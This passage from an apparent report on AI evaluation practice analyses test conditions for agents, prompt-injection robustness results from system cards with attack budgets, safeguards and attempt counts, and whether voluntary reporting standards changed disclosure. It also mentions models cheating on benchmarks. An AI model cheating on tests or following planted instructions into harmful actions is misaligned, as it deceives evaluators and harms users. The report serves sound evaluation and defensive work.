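For agents that work on long tasks, the token budget probably changes the score most. AISI found large effects across several models and benchmarks, with larger effects for newer models. Testers also set very different limits. AISI alone has used from 2.5 million to 100 million tokens per task.

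Scaffold probably has the second-largest effect. It made a large difference on CORE-Bench, but a small or uncertain one in the study by Vats and Golev. Scaffold may well matter more than token budget for short tasks, or in areas such as healthcare where AISI saw no gain from more tokens.

The rule for combining attempts ranks third. It can double a score, as in METR's example, but testers can report it in one sentence. The number of runs matters less, except on small benchmarks. Task exclusions matter least, unless the tester has left out a large share of the tasks.

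Cheating has no fixed place in this order. It changed GPT‑5.6 Sol's score more than any other condition did, but it barely affected the scores of most models in the US centre's review. A tester can't know how much it affects a given model's score without checking.

This ranking is tentative because the studies measure different things. A gain of 8 percentage points in solved tasks, 59% more steps and a sevenfold increase in time horizon have no common scale. Time horizons can make a change look dramatic, since a modest improvement on the longest tasks can multiply the estimate. The changes to the test conditions are also hard to compare, because AISI multiplied the token budget by 10 or 20 and there is no equivalent measure for a change of scaffold.

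Published examples are also likely to show unusually large effects, because people rarely write about benchmarks where a new scaffold made no difference. A fairer ranking would need a study that varied all these conditions on the same tasks with the same models, which none of the studies described here did.

### Fields that affect each other

The effect of one condition often depends on another. Rodionov found that the new instruction improved the agent's scores but also increased its token cost. The agent may have used its information better, or it may simply have done more work, and the experiments can't separate the two. The comparison by Vats and Golev has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Two of their scaffolds stopped after 40 turns, while OpenCode had no such limit, and 12% to 29% of its runs lasted at least 40 turns.

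The token budget and the number of attempts are also hard to separate. As AISI points out, a tester can use the same number of tokens for one long run or several short ones. For example, 50 million tokens could go to a single attempt or to 20 attempts of 2.5 million each. A long run gives the agent time to find and correct its mistakes, while several short runs give it more chances to start well. If a report gives only the total, readers can't tell which the tester chose.

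The scaffold can change how often an agent cheats. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the task both affect the rate. Two testers who score the same model in the same way may get different results because only one of them used a prompt that discouraged cheating.

Testers therefore can't measure each condition once and add up the effects. If they can run a large benchmark only four times, they would usually learn more by trying two scaffolds at two token budgets than by repeating one set-up. Repeated runs would give a more precise score for that set-up, but testers couldn't tell from them whether a better scaffold still has an advantage when both agents have plenty of tokens.

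## Attack sets and safeguard settings: what to report and what to withhold

A security test adds an attacker, so the score depends on the attacker's skill as well as the agent's. If a developer reports that its agent resisted 99% of attacks, the agent may be secure or the attacks may have been feeble. To tell which, a reader needs six facts that a coding score doesn't require:

- where the attacks came from
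- whether the attacker fixed them in advance or adapted them to the system
- how many attempts the attacker had at each target
- the attacker's budget and access
- what counted as a success
- which safeguards were on

Most of the published numbers concern *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read during a task, such as an email or a web page. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported such tests in system cards released two days apart in September 2026.

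### The attacker behind the number

Both developers used a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions in attacking AI models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept 1,804 attacks that worked well across several models. The attacks cover 37 scenarios.

Competitors tailor their attacks to the models in the competition, so those models usually do worse on the benchmark than models that weren't included. Anthropic therefore left out the models that competitors had recently targeted, which also allowed it to add nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

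Such changes make scores from different editions hard to compare. In July, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Claude Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for Opus 5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported 27.0% for Sol. The ratio between the two models fell from ten to less than six, although neither model was new. The change in attacks probably explains much of this, but Anthropic had also changed which safeguards were on.

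The effect of a better attacker is clearer in Anthropic's coding tests. These give Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan recently built a stronger version, which it trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against each model with extended thinking on. The "probes" in the last column are software that checks the output of an agent's tools for planted instructions before the model acts on it.

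| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |

Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much worse against the stronger one, which a reader could not have predicted from the first set of results alone.

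A report that calls an attacker "adaptive" should specify whether it adapted to the tasks, the model or the safeguards. Anthropic presents the Shade evaluations as tests against adversaries who refine their attacks, but Gray Swan trained the earlier version of Shade on older Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones. The training covered the test scenarios but not the models under test.

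A model can also have an unfair advantage if its developer trained it against the attacker used to test it. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red for both training and testing. In OpenAI's internal tests of *prompt injection*, GPT-6 Astra resisted planted instructions 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. For a separate test of *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. It doesn't say whether it did the same for prompt injection. If it didn't, some of Astra's gain may be specific to GPT-Red.

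The attacker's budget and access are harder to set realistically. Anthropic calls its coding and computer-use tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection with every attempt. That reasoning works for an attack on one company, but Anthropic also points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. Such an attacker never has to try the same target twice. If an attempt costs $2 and 1% of attempts succeed, a success costs $200 on average, which would be cheap for a company's customer records.

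The definition of success also has to match the harm being tested. The Gray Swan benchmark tests for irreversible harmful actions, such as destroying data or making an unintended payment. A tester who also counted harmless lapses would report a higher success rate for the same attacks. Even real successes can vary in severity. Anthropic reports that it checked the successful attacks in its browser tests by hand and found that all of them occurred in low-severity scenarios.

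### From one attempt to a hundred

If each of an attacker's *k* attempts succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 1%, that chance is about 9.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred.

Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an earlier Gray Swan test, in which 4.7% of single attempts succeeded. The table compares the measured results with those from the formula.

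| Attempts | Formula, *p* = 1% | Formula, *p* = 4.7% | Measured for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula predicts fairly well at ten attempts but badly at a hundred, most likely because successes cluster on easy targets, much as an agent's failures cluster on hard tasks. In an extreme case, attacks always succeed on one target in a hundred and never on the others. The average success rate is then 1% per attempt, but an attacker who picks one target at random and attacks it a hundred times still has only a 1% chance of success.

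Anthropic's earlier coding test shows the same pattern. About 9.3% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. If all 40 scenarios had been equally vulnerable, attackers would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in each within 200 attempts, but they never succeeded in nine of them.

Other kinds of dependence can raise the risk. An attacker who learns from failures will do better on later attempts, so a formula based on the first attempt underestimates the risk. If an attacker sends one email to a thousand inboxes that the same model reads, the attack may work on hundreds of them or on almost none. Detection lowers the risk, because an attacker who is blocked after five attempts gets no benefit from the other 195.

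A report therefore needs both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of targets that were compromised, with the number of attempts made on each target. OpenAI's internal figure of 99.79% for Astra is an average per query, while Gray Swan's estimate for the same model is an 8.5% chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts. These figures don't conflict, because they use different measures and come from different attacks, but a reader who saw only the first would probably think Astra was safer than a reader who saw only the second would.

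Comparing scores from different developers is even riskier. VentureBeat warns against comparing an OpenAI score of 0.963 with Anthropic's 31.5%. OpenAI's figure is the share of known attacks that a model resisted on one *surface*, or kind of environment where an agent works. Anthropic's is the share of an adaptive attacker's attempts that succeeded in 129 browser environments.

### Safeguards on and safeguards off

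Active safeguards can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards, could run a deceptive campaign on simulated social media. A version with reduced harmlessness training had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios. The fully trained model refused to take part. If Anthropic had reported only the refusals, readers would not have learned what the model could do for someone who got around them.

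STREAM includes a criterion on mitigations because they can hide a model's capabilities from a test. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a model trained to forget hazardous biological knowledge. A test might show that the knowledge is gone, although a determined attacker could still retrieve it. Their sample answer therefore describes both the safeguards and the effort spent trying to get around them. In it, fictional testers spent 240 person-hours developing ways around three safeguards, and another 12 on one evaluation where the model often refused.

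OpenAI advises outside evaluators to say whether refusals affected a capability result and how many samples the refusals compromised. Suppose a model solves 12 of 40 hacking tasks, refuses 10 and fails the other 18. Its score is 30%, but it solved 40% of the tasks it attempted, and it could have reached 55% if it had solved every task it refused. Readers can calculate this range from the number of refusals, which takes one line to report and gives attackers nothing useful.

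Results with safeguards off can be just as misleading about a product. In Anthropic's browser tests, 29 of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded without safeguards. None succeeded in "auto mode", which adds the probes and a classifier that can block dangerous actions. Anthropic was testing Claude Cowork, where the probes are always on, so the configuration without safeguards doesn't exist in that product. The protected result is the relevant one for a customer assessing the risk of using Cowork, though a customer building a different product on the same model might need the unprotected result.

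Press coverage can easily omit these conditions. In July, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result was good, but it covered only one surface, one set of attacks and one safeguard setting. Anthropic's September browser tests of the same model again found no successful attacks in auto mode, but attacks worked in 7 of 110 scenarios without safeguards. In the coding tests, the stronger version of Shade succeeded in 18.2% of attempts even with the probes on.

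Safeguards can change which model answers. When Anthropic's cyber classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 can answer instead. In the coding test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the valid requests sent to Fable 5.1. Anthropic attributes Fable 5.1's poor result compared with Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 almost entirely to this substitution, so a safeguard against misuse apparently made the system easier to hijack.

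None of the attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier had already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking, and the remaining attacks may have been less dangerous.

Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep its blocking classifiers on, as part of stricter security for external tests. The precaution is understandable with a model this capable, but it means outsiders often measure a combination of two models, so reports need to include how often the second model answered. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the second model answered 23% of the time in tests of Fable 5.1 and 60% of the time in tests of Fable 5.

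### Two system cards compared

The September cards show how much two developers can differ even when they use the same outside benchmark. The table covers only their prompt-injection tests.

| Field | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Source of attacks | Gray Swan's competitions and its automated attacker; professional red-teamers for browsers | Gray Swan's competitions; OpenAI's own automated attacker |
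| Fixed or adapted | Stated for each test | Fixed for the benchmark; unclear for internal tests |
| Attempts per target | 1, 10 and 15 on the benchmark; 200 for coding and computer use; 10 for browsers | 1, 10 and 15 on the benchmark; internal results averaged per query |
| Budget and access | Practice on the test scenarios, but no cost or computing time | Number of attempts on the benchmark only |
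| Success | Harmful actions on the benchmark; an automatic check for browsers | Harmful actions on the benchmark; no detailed rule for internal tests |
| Safeguards | Results with and without injection defences in most tests; share of requests that another model answered | "Safeguards-enabled" on the benchmark, with no list |
| Benchmark result, 15 attempts | 1.0% | 8.5% |

Anthropic's reporting is clearly fuller, especially on safeguards. Its model has the better score in the last row and may well be more resistant to these attacks, but the two tests may have used different safeguards. Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 without the special defences against injection, while OpenAI describes its entry only as a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint". If OpenAI had turned on extra defences, the real difference between the models would be larger than the difference in their scores. A short list of the active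 safeguards would show whether it had. OpenAI also reports 1,810 attacks in the benchmark and Anthropic reports 1,804, but this difference probably has little effect.

Anthropic's card also shows that testers can fill in a field wrongly without knowing it. Gray Swan discovered that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, because a default setting had changed. In the corrected computer-use results, 0.18% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded with thinking and 3.57% without, a twentyfold difference. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction.

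Some developers have disclosed much less. VentureBeat found that Google's launch materials for Gemini 3 (2025) claimed stronger resistance to prompt injection but gave no number. Short summaries also leave out details. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than Sol without describing any test, though it refers readers to the full card.

### What to withhold, and from whom

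The Canadian AI Safety Institute's post on ISED's website treats openness as the default but identifies three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold, two for safety reasons and one to protect the test.

Some datasets are themselves dangerous, such as detailed questions and answers about making weapons. The institute suggests that evaluators describe how they created and checked the data, and perhaps publish artificial examples. Publishing a complete account of what adversarial testing found is also dangerous, because attackers could use it as instructions. Published test questions may also end up in the training data of later models. To limit this contamination, the institute recommends withholding a large part of the test set. Testers can also use the withheld questions to check whether a model has seen the public ones.

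All three reasons apply to attack sets. The Gray Swan attacks are especially risky to publish because the firm chose ones that work on many models. Attacks can also remain dangerous after a developer replaces a model. Those in Anthropic's browser tests came from work on Opus 4.7, and some still succeed against newer models running without safeguards. Publication could also spoil the benchmark, since a developer could train a model to resist those particular attacks without making it much safer against new ones.

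The institute's solution is to give different audiences different amounts of detail:

- The public gets enough to understand the result, with as little risk of misuse as possible.
- Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent oversight organisations, can get more sensitive information under suitable controls.
- Developers and system owners may need the full findings, including the vulnerabilities, so that they can fix them.

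This is sensible, but the institute also says that public reports should leave out every feature of the metrics, protocol and test sets that could help an attacker. A cautious developer could use that rule to justify withholding almost anything, since even an attack success rate could help criminals choose an agent.

The better test for withholding a fact is whether it would save an attacker significant work. Most of the six fields at the start of this section would not. Attackers gain very little from knowing that a tester made 200 attempts, counted unauthorised payments as successes and left the probes off. Anthropic's card covers most of these fields without printing the attacks, which is good evidence that this level of disclosure is practical.

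Whether to report results by surface is a harder decision. On the Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 4.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 when it operated a computer through the screen, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. Publishing these figures could help attackers choose a target, but they could probably find the weakest surface by experimenting. Withholding them would harm buyers more than it would hinder attackers. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in one coding environment, while 200 attempts on a screen-based system succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards. An average of the two would have overstated the risk for customers using the coding environment and understated it for those using the screen-based system.

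Developers have a much stronger case for withholding the text of successful attacks, what those attacks have in common, and the exact rules that trigger a safeguard. The same is true of results on individual scenarios that would reveal an unfixed weakness. Developers can still report publicly how many attacks there were, what kinds of harm they aimed at, and how many succeeded. As in a rollout card, they should also state what they withheld and why.

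### Attestation by a third party

A developer that is allowed to withhold dangerous details can also hide a weak test. STREAM addresses this with the independent confirmation mentioned earlier, which McCaslin and colleagues call *third-party attestation*. A developer loses no points for omitting details if its report includes a statement from an organisation that has received them, such as a government AI institute. The same applies to details that STREAM doesn't flag as sensitive, if the developer reasonably believes that publishing them would be against the public interest.

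Third-party review suits attack sets well because an outsider can check their quality without publishing them. But STREAM is vague about what the outsider has to do. It generally calls for an attestation "relevant to this information", while in a footnote on ways around safeguards it asks only that the developer share them with at least one third party. An institute could therefore confirm that it received the file without reviewing the contents.

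In a useful attestation, reviewers would state what they saw and checked. For a prompt-injection test, they might confirm that the attacks match the public description, that the safeguard settings are correct, and that they got similar results when they ran a sample of the attacks themselves. They should also say whether they consider the attacks strong enough to support the developer's claim. This judgement is the most valuable because a secret set of weak attacks could pass all the other checks.

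Independence is also a matter of degree. Gray Swan runs its benchmark itself, which is better than having each developer grade its own model. But it built the benchmark with model developers and the British and American institutes, and Anthropic uses Gray Swan's automated attacker. These ties don't make the results wrong, and a firm without access to the models could hardly test them. The Canadian institute advises evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. Anyone who signs an attestation should do the same, including stating who paid for the work and whether the developer could veto the statement.

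## Whether voluntary standards have changed what developers report

A voluntary standard has worked if developers disclose more because of it. To test this, researchers have to grade developers' reports from before and after the standard with the same rubric, then rule out other possible causes, such as a rival's disclosures, a coming law, or embarrassing criticism.

STREAM's effect on reporting is easier to isolate than that of most standards, because its first version covers only chemical and biological tests. Suppose that 3 of 10 reports on such tests stated the token limit before STREAM came out, and 8 of 10 did afterwards. If reports on hacking tests, which STREAM v1 doesn't cover, went from 3 of 10 to 7 of 10 over the same period, most of the improvement probably had some other cause. The comparison would be imperfect, since a developer that adopts STREAM for biology may use the same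 template for hacking.

No study yet seems to have measured whether STREAM, or any other standard that covers agent tests, has changed what developers report. There are several baselines, and one index has graded companies twice on the same questions.

### Three system cards from before STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* grades three system cards from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its three authors, who also helped write STREAM, picked cards among the most detailed of the time. Some other companies had published no card for their flagship model, or had said too little about chemical and biological tests for a useful comparison.

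Two of the authors graded most tests independently and wrote down a reason for each judgement. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. Only one author did the first grading of the Gemini card, for lack of time. The authors sent the grades to each company's safety team for comment before finalising them.

Each criterion received the best grade that any test in any of the cards achieved. On this generous measure, the cards together at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria and fully met eight of those. No single test did nearly as well. OpenAI's card at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory troubleshooting, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. The best-reported test in Anthropic's card at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria, and the best-reported test in Google's met 5 of 19.

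The developers could therefore improve their reporting a lot just by copying one another. All three cards included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which also asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work. Google gave labelled confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, and the other two did the reverse.

Expert scores can change what a reader concludes. Google's card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it performed well. In a later comparison with published expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. However, the experts had answered a harder version of one of these tests.

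None of the cards met any of the remaining seven criteria, even partly. One of these covers elicitation and is probably the most important for agents. Many cards gave some basic information about prompts or tools, but not enough for half a point. Other unmet criteria require example questions and a statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

The paper suggests that developers may withhold elicitation details because they could help attackers or have commercial value. In that case, it recommends third-party attestation, as STREAM does. Developers may also not have thought to include the details, and the grades don't show which explanation is correct.

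When a developer doesn't explain a change in a test's format, readers can miss a difference between models. OpenAI stated in its card that o3 took a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so o3 appeared to be no better. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer. On that version, SecureBio found that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version may have been close to the highest it could measure.

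SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's card came out, so OpenAI could hardly have mentioned it. OpenAI did not hide the format, but it left out a sentence readers needed on what the format meant for the comparison. It included such a sentence for ProtocolQA when it changed that test.

All three cards came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM's release in August, so their grades can't show any effect of the standard. The grades are a useful but narrow baseline. The authors graded three cards on one type of risk, against their own standard, and say that reasonable observers could disagree with some of the grades. They have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time, but they didn't measure this.

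### What agent benchmark papers disclose

A second baseline covers agents directly but comes from benchmark papers instead of system cards. Moghadasi and Ghaderi graded twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, eight of them for agents and four for language models. The latter are older tests such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. They scored each paper on five fields, giving 0 if the information is absent, 0.5 if it is partial and 1 if the paper discloses it. A paper's grade is the unweighted average of the fields that apply.

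The scorers began without a written rulebook and had to add one by the fourth paper. Under its rules, a paper that reports "greedy decoding", which means the model always picked the most likely next word, gets only partial credit if it doesn't also report how many attempts the model had at each task. Naming the software environment also earns only partial credit, because its maintainers can change what the name refers to. Full credit requires a digest, a code calculated from the environment's contents that changes whenever they change. For the failure field, a description of typical mistakes earns no credit unless it includes categories and counts.

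| Field | Agent papers (8) | Older benchmarks (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported the tokens, time or money its runs used, which is the clearest gap. One came close by giving the approximate number of model calls. None got full credit for the scaffold field either, mainly because none identified its environment by digest.

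The difference between the two groups comes from benchmark identity, cost and failures. Moghadasi and Ghaderi attribute part of it to the scaffold field, which applies only to agents. But in their data, the agent papers did slightly better on that field than on the others, so removing it would lower their average from 0.38 to 0.36.

The original SWE-bench paper and GAIA received the lowest grade, 0.20. SWE-bench's grade depends partly on interpretation. The paper got zero for the scaffold field because it tested models directly, without an agent scaffold. If the graders had marked the field inapplicable, the paper would have received 0.25. AgentBench received the highest grade of the eight agent papers, 0.70, partly because it includes a table that counts each kind of failure.

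Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that this was a pilot. One person graded each paper in a single pass, and for two papers the grader relied on an abstract and a code repository because the full text wouldn't load properly. They think a second grader could reasonably move two or three grades in either direction. More importantly for developers' reports, the graded papers introduced benchmarks, and later users of those benchmarks may disclose more. A recent SWE-bench result, for example, would presumably get some credit for disclosing its scaffold.

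Every zero in the audit was for an omission, and the grader found no false statements about how a test had been run. If the usual problem is that nobody wrote the details down, software that records them automatically could fix much of it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote additions of about 30 lines that do this for two open-source agents. They don't claim that anyone has adopted the additions, and they describe the record of voluntary standards in machine learning as mixed.

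### A hundred thousand scores

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe software they built to collect published scores and show readers which details came with each one, without asking developers to fill in another form. They argue that forms completed by hand duplicate work and have rarely been widely adopted.

The framework is based on 52 papers about evaluation practice and was checked in interviews with about a dozen engineers, evaluators and policy staff. The software takes scores and test settings from a community database called Every Eval Ever and adds benchmark descriptions that a language model compiled from papers and repositories.

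It also traces each score to a specific measurement. For instance, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, as listed by the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each score, the cards show whether the settings needed to repeat the test are present, how well the benchmark is documented, who reported the score, and whether other reports used a comparable set-up. They give no overall grade.

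Reuel and colleagues applied this to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results (101,843 in the abstract, 101,955 in the body). The table lists what was missing. In it, a "combination" is one model measured by one metric on one benchmark.

| Missing information | How often |
|---|---|
| At least one of the basic settings | 96.5% of 50,461 combinations |
| Limit on output tokens | 95.6% of combinations |
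| Temperature | 93.9% of combinations |
| Evaluation plan and limits, for agent tests | 100% of agent combinations |
| A report from a second party | 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |

The median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in. Missing settings matter most when scores conflict, because readers then cannot find out why. Of 181 groups of scores that came from more than one organisation, 94 contained differences larger than the 5% threshold.

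The 100% figure for agent tests can't be true of everything testers publish, because Epoch AI, for one, states its token limits for SWE-bench Verified. A field may be empty because the tester never disclosed the detail, or because the database never captured it. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they also describe the gaps as "properties of the public reporting record". That is too strong for a field that is empty in every agent result, since a limitation of the software is at least as likely.

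The same problem affects the comparison of developers with outside testers. For the 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported, developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while outside testers' entries included 16.6% of them. Some of the difference may reflect how the scores entered the database. Common evaluation programs log their settings, and the database can import those logs, while a developer's score may come from a launch post or a PDF.

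The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers*, a guide on the project's website, tells developers that the project treats an undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made". A developer might reasonably object if its system card does state the detail, such as a token limit, but only on page 90. More usefully, the guide asks developers to publish the name and version of the evaluation software, the sampling settings and the exact part of the benchmark they used. It reports that only about 3% of scores currently have a fully documented set-up.

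Evaluation Cards could eventually provide good evidence of whether reporting has changed. The project keeps dated, unedited snapshots, so anyone will be able to compare the figures over time. They would still need to check whether an increase came from better reports or from better software for finding them.

### Two transparency indices

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers grade AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, provides the closest thing to a proper before-and-after comparison. The first two editions, in 2023 and 2024, used the same indicators, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. In the second round, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) concludes that the index "likely contributes" to the improvement.

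The index seems to have prompted some of the increase in scores, because companies disclosed much of the new information in reports they prepared for it. But scores also rose because the grading changed. In 2023 the researchers graded ten companies on public information, and in 2024 they graded 14 companies that had agreed to submit a report. Companies that are willing to take part and know the questions tend to do better. Most of the indicators also cover topics other than test conditions, such as training data and usage policies.

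The average score fell from 58 to 40 in the next edition, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier progress as having deteriorated. But the 18-point fall doesn't measure how much less companies disclosed, because the rubric changed too. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 had changed and only nine were the same. Many had become stricter. For instance, a company now has to publish both its code and its prompts before the index counts an evaluation as reproducible. Some companies did stop disclosing information, including AI21 Labs, which stopped disclosing its training compute.

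Seven companies submitted a report in 2025, half as many as the year before, and the researchers had to compile reports for six others. Companies gave various reasons for declining, and one said its team was too busy. An index that depends on companies' cooperation can lose much of its influence when they stop responding.

The 2025 indicators on evaluation provide another baseline. Of the 13 companies, 12 published results of capability tests for their flagship models. Only two, AI21 Labs and IBM, released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the models' training data.

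Wan and colleagues attribute the pattern to incentives. Companies volunteer good capability scores because they help sell models, but the details behind a score attract few customers. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little reason to aim for the top. If so, public grading may lead companies to fill in only a few easy fields.

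The 2025 edition also hints that the effects of voluntary standards will be hard to separate from those of law. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than those that didn't. But most of the difference came from areas such as usage policies, and companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

Reporting is worse for agents as products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, including chat assistants, web browsers and business software. Only four had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers reported capability benchmarks for nine agents, but disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 and no information about third-party testing for 23.

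A card for the underlying model can't provide this missing information, because it describes the model in a different scaffold, with different tools and safeguards. Perplexity's Comet browser, for example, can carry out whole tasks without asking the user, but Staufer and colleagues found no benchmark results or safety tests specific to it.

Many of the companies in this index build on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google instead of training their own. STREAM and most similar standards are written for model developers, so these companies may not think the standards apply to them. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index's 2024 edition used different fields and different criteria for including agents, so comparing the two editions can't show whether reporting has improved.

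### Signs of change since STREAM

There doesn't appear to be a second STREAM grading of more recent cards, so evidence from after August 2025 is scattered. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, keeps a table of what developers report about dangerous abilities. One edition, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), came out in July, a month before STREAM, and another followed in November. A November entry on hacking tests records that a system card described the test environment, the agent's tools, the baselines and the metrics. A July entry, on a different kind of test, mostly lists the names of five evaluations. The tables describe reports without grading them against fixed criteria, so they are better for finding examples than for measuring change.

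One clear change is that Anthropic, which at first left a few tasks out of SWE-bench Verified, later ran all 500. This is better than disclosing an exclusion. Reporting standards probably had little to do with it, though, because developers leave tasks out mainly when the tasks won't run on their machines, a problem engineers can fix.

OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators is another sign that developers take the subject seriously, though it doesn't bind OpenAI's own system cards. STREAM has also influenced other standards writers. Wan and colleagues cite it among the sources for their evaluation indicators, but this is weak evidence of independent uptake because Rishi Bommasani worked on both.

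The previous section compared two more recent examples, the September 2026 system cards for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. That comparison was small, original to this report, and about prompt injection rather than capability. Both developers stated the number of attempts on the benchmark they shared, but Anthropic said much more about safeguards.

The field on which the two cards agree, the number of attempts, may come more from the benchmark than from any standard. Gray Swan runs the benchmark for both developers and reports results by number of attempts, so neither developer had to decide whether to disclose it. If that is typical, a benchmark's operator can standardise a field faster than a checklist can, at least for tests the operator runs itself.

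Even a model card that cited STREAM would be weak evidence that the standard changed what the developer reports, because the developer may have already reported most of what the standard covers. Stronger evidence would be a field, most obviously elicitation, that was empty in all the earlier cards and that several developers filled in soon after the standard came out, preferably using the standard's own terms.

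### What happened with older standards

Model cards show that judging a standard by how many people use its format can be misleading. The format spread very widely, but many people who used it left out the parts that a careful reader would need most. *What an Accessible AI Transparency Report Should Look Like*, by tairc, describes a 2024 study in which Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, the website where developers share models. The sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact were among those filled in least often.

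Medicine has better evidence, because researchers have studied trial reports for decades. In 2012, a Cochrane review by Turner and colleagues combined 50 evaluations of the CONSORT reporting guideline, covering 16,604 trials. Reports in journals that endorsed the guideline were more complete on 25 of 27 measures than reports in journals that didn't, but only five of the differences were statistically significant.

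The largest difference was in allocation concealment, which means preventing the staff who enrol patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. About 45% of reports in endorsing journals described it adequately, compared with 22% in other journals. If CONSORT caused that difference, the improvement was big, but more than half of the reports in endorsing journals still lacked an adequate description.

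CONSORT may not have caused all of the improvement in reporting. Journals chose whether to endorse the guideline, and those that did may already have had more demanding editors. Few evaluations of CONSORT adjusted for such differences.

Experience with trials probably overstates how much a voluntary standard would change what AI developers report. A journal editor can send a paper back until the authors add the missing item. Nobody has that power over a system card, which the developer writes, approves and publishes itself, often on the day it starts selling the model. Trials also resemble one another much more than agent tests do, so a reporting checklist for trials stays current longer.

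Whoever runs a leaderboard may be the nearest equivalent to an editor. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that a leaderboard could accept a file of test conditions with each score and show readers which fields the submitter had filled in. The leaderboard could do this without running any models or getting other leaderboards to agree. A stricter leaderboard could refuse scores submitted without the file. Neither policy would affect tests of dangerous abilities that are reported only in a developer's own card, which are the tests STREAM was written for.

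### Has practice moved?

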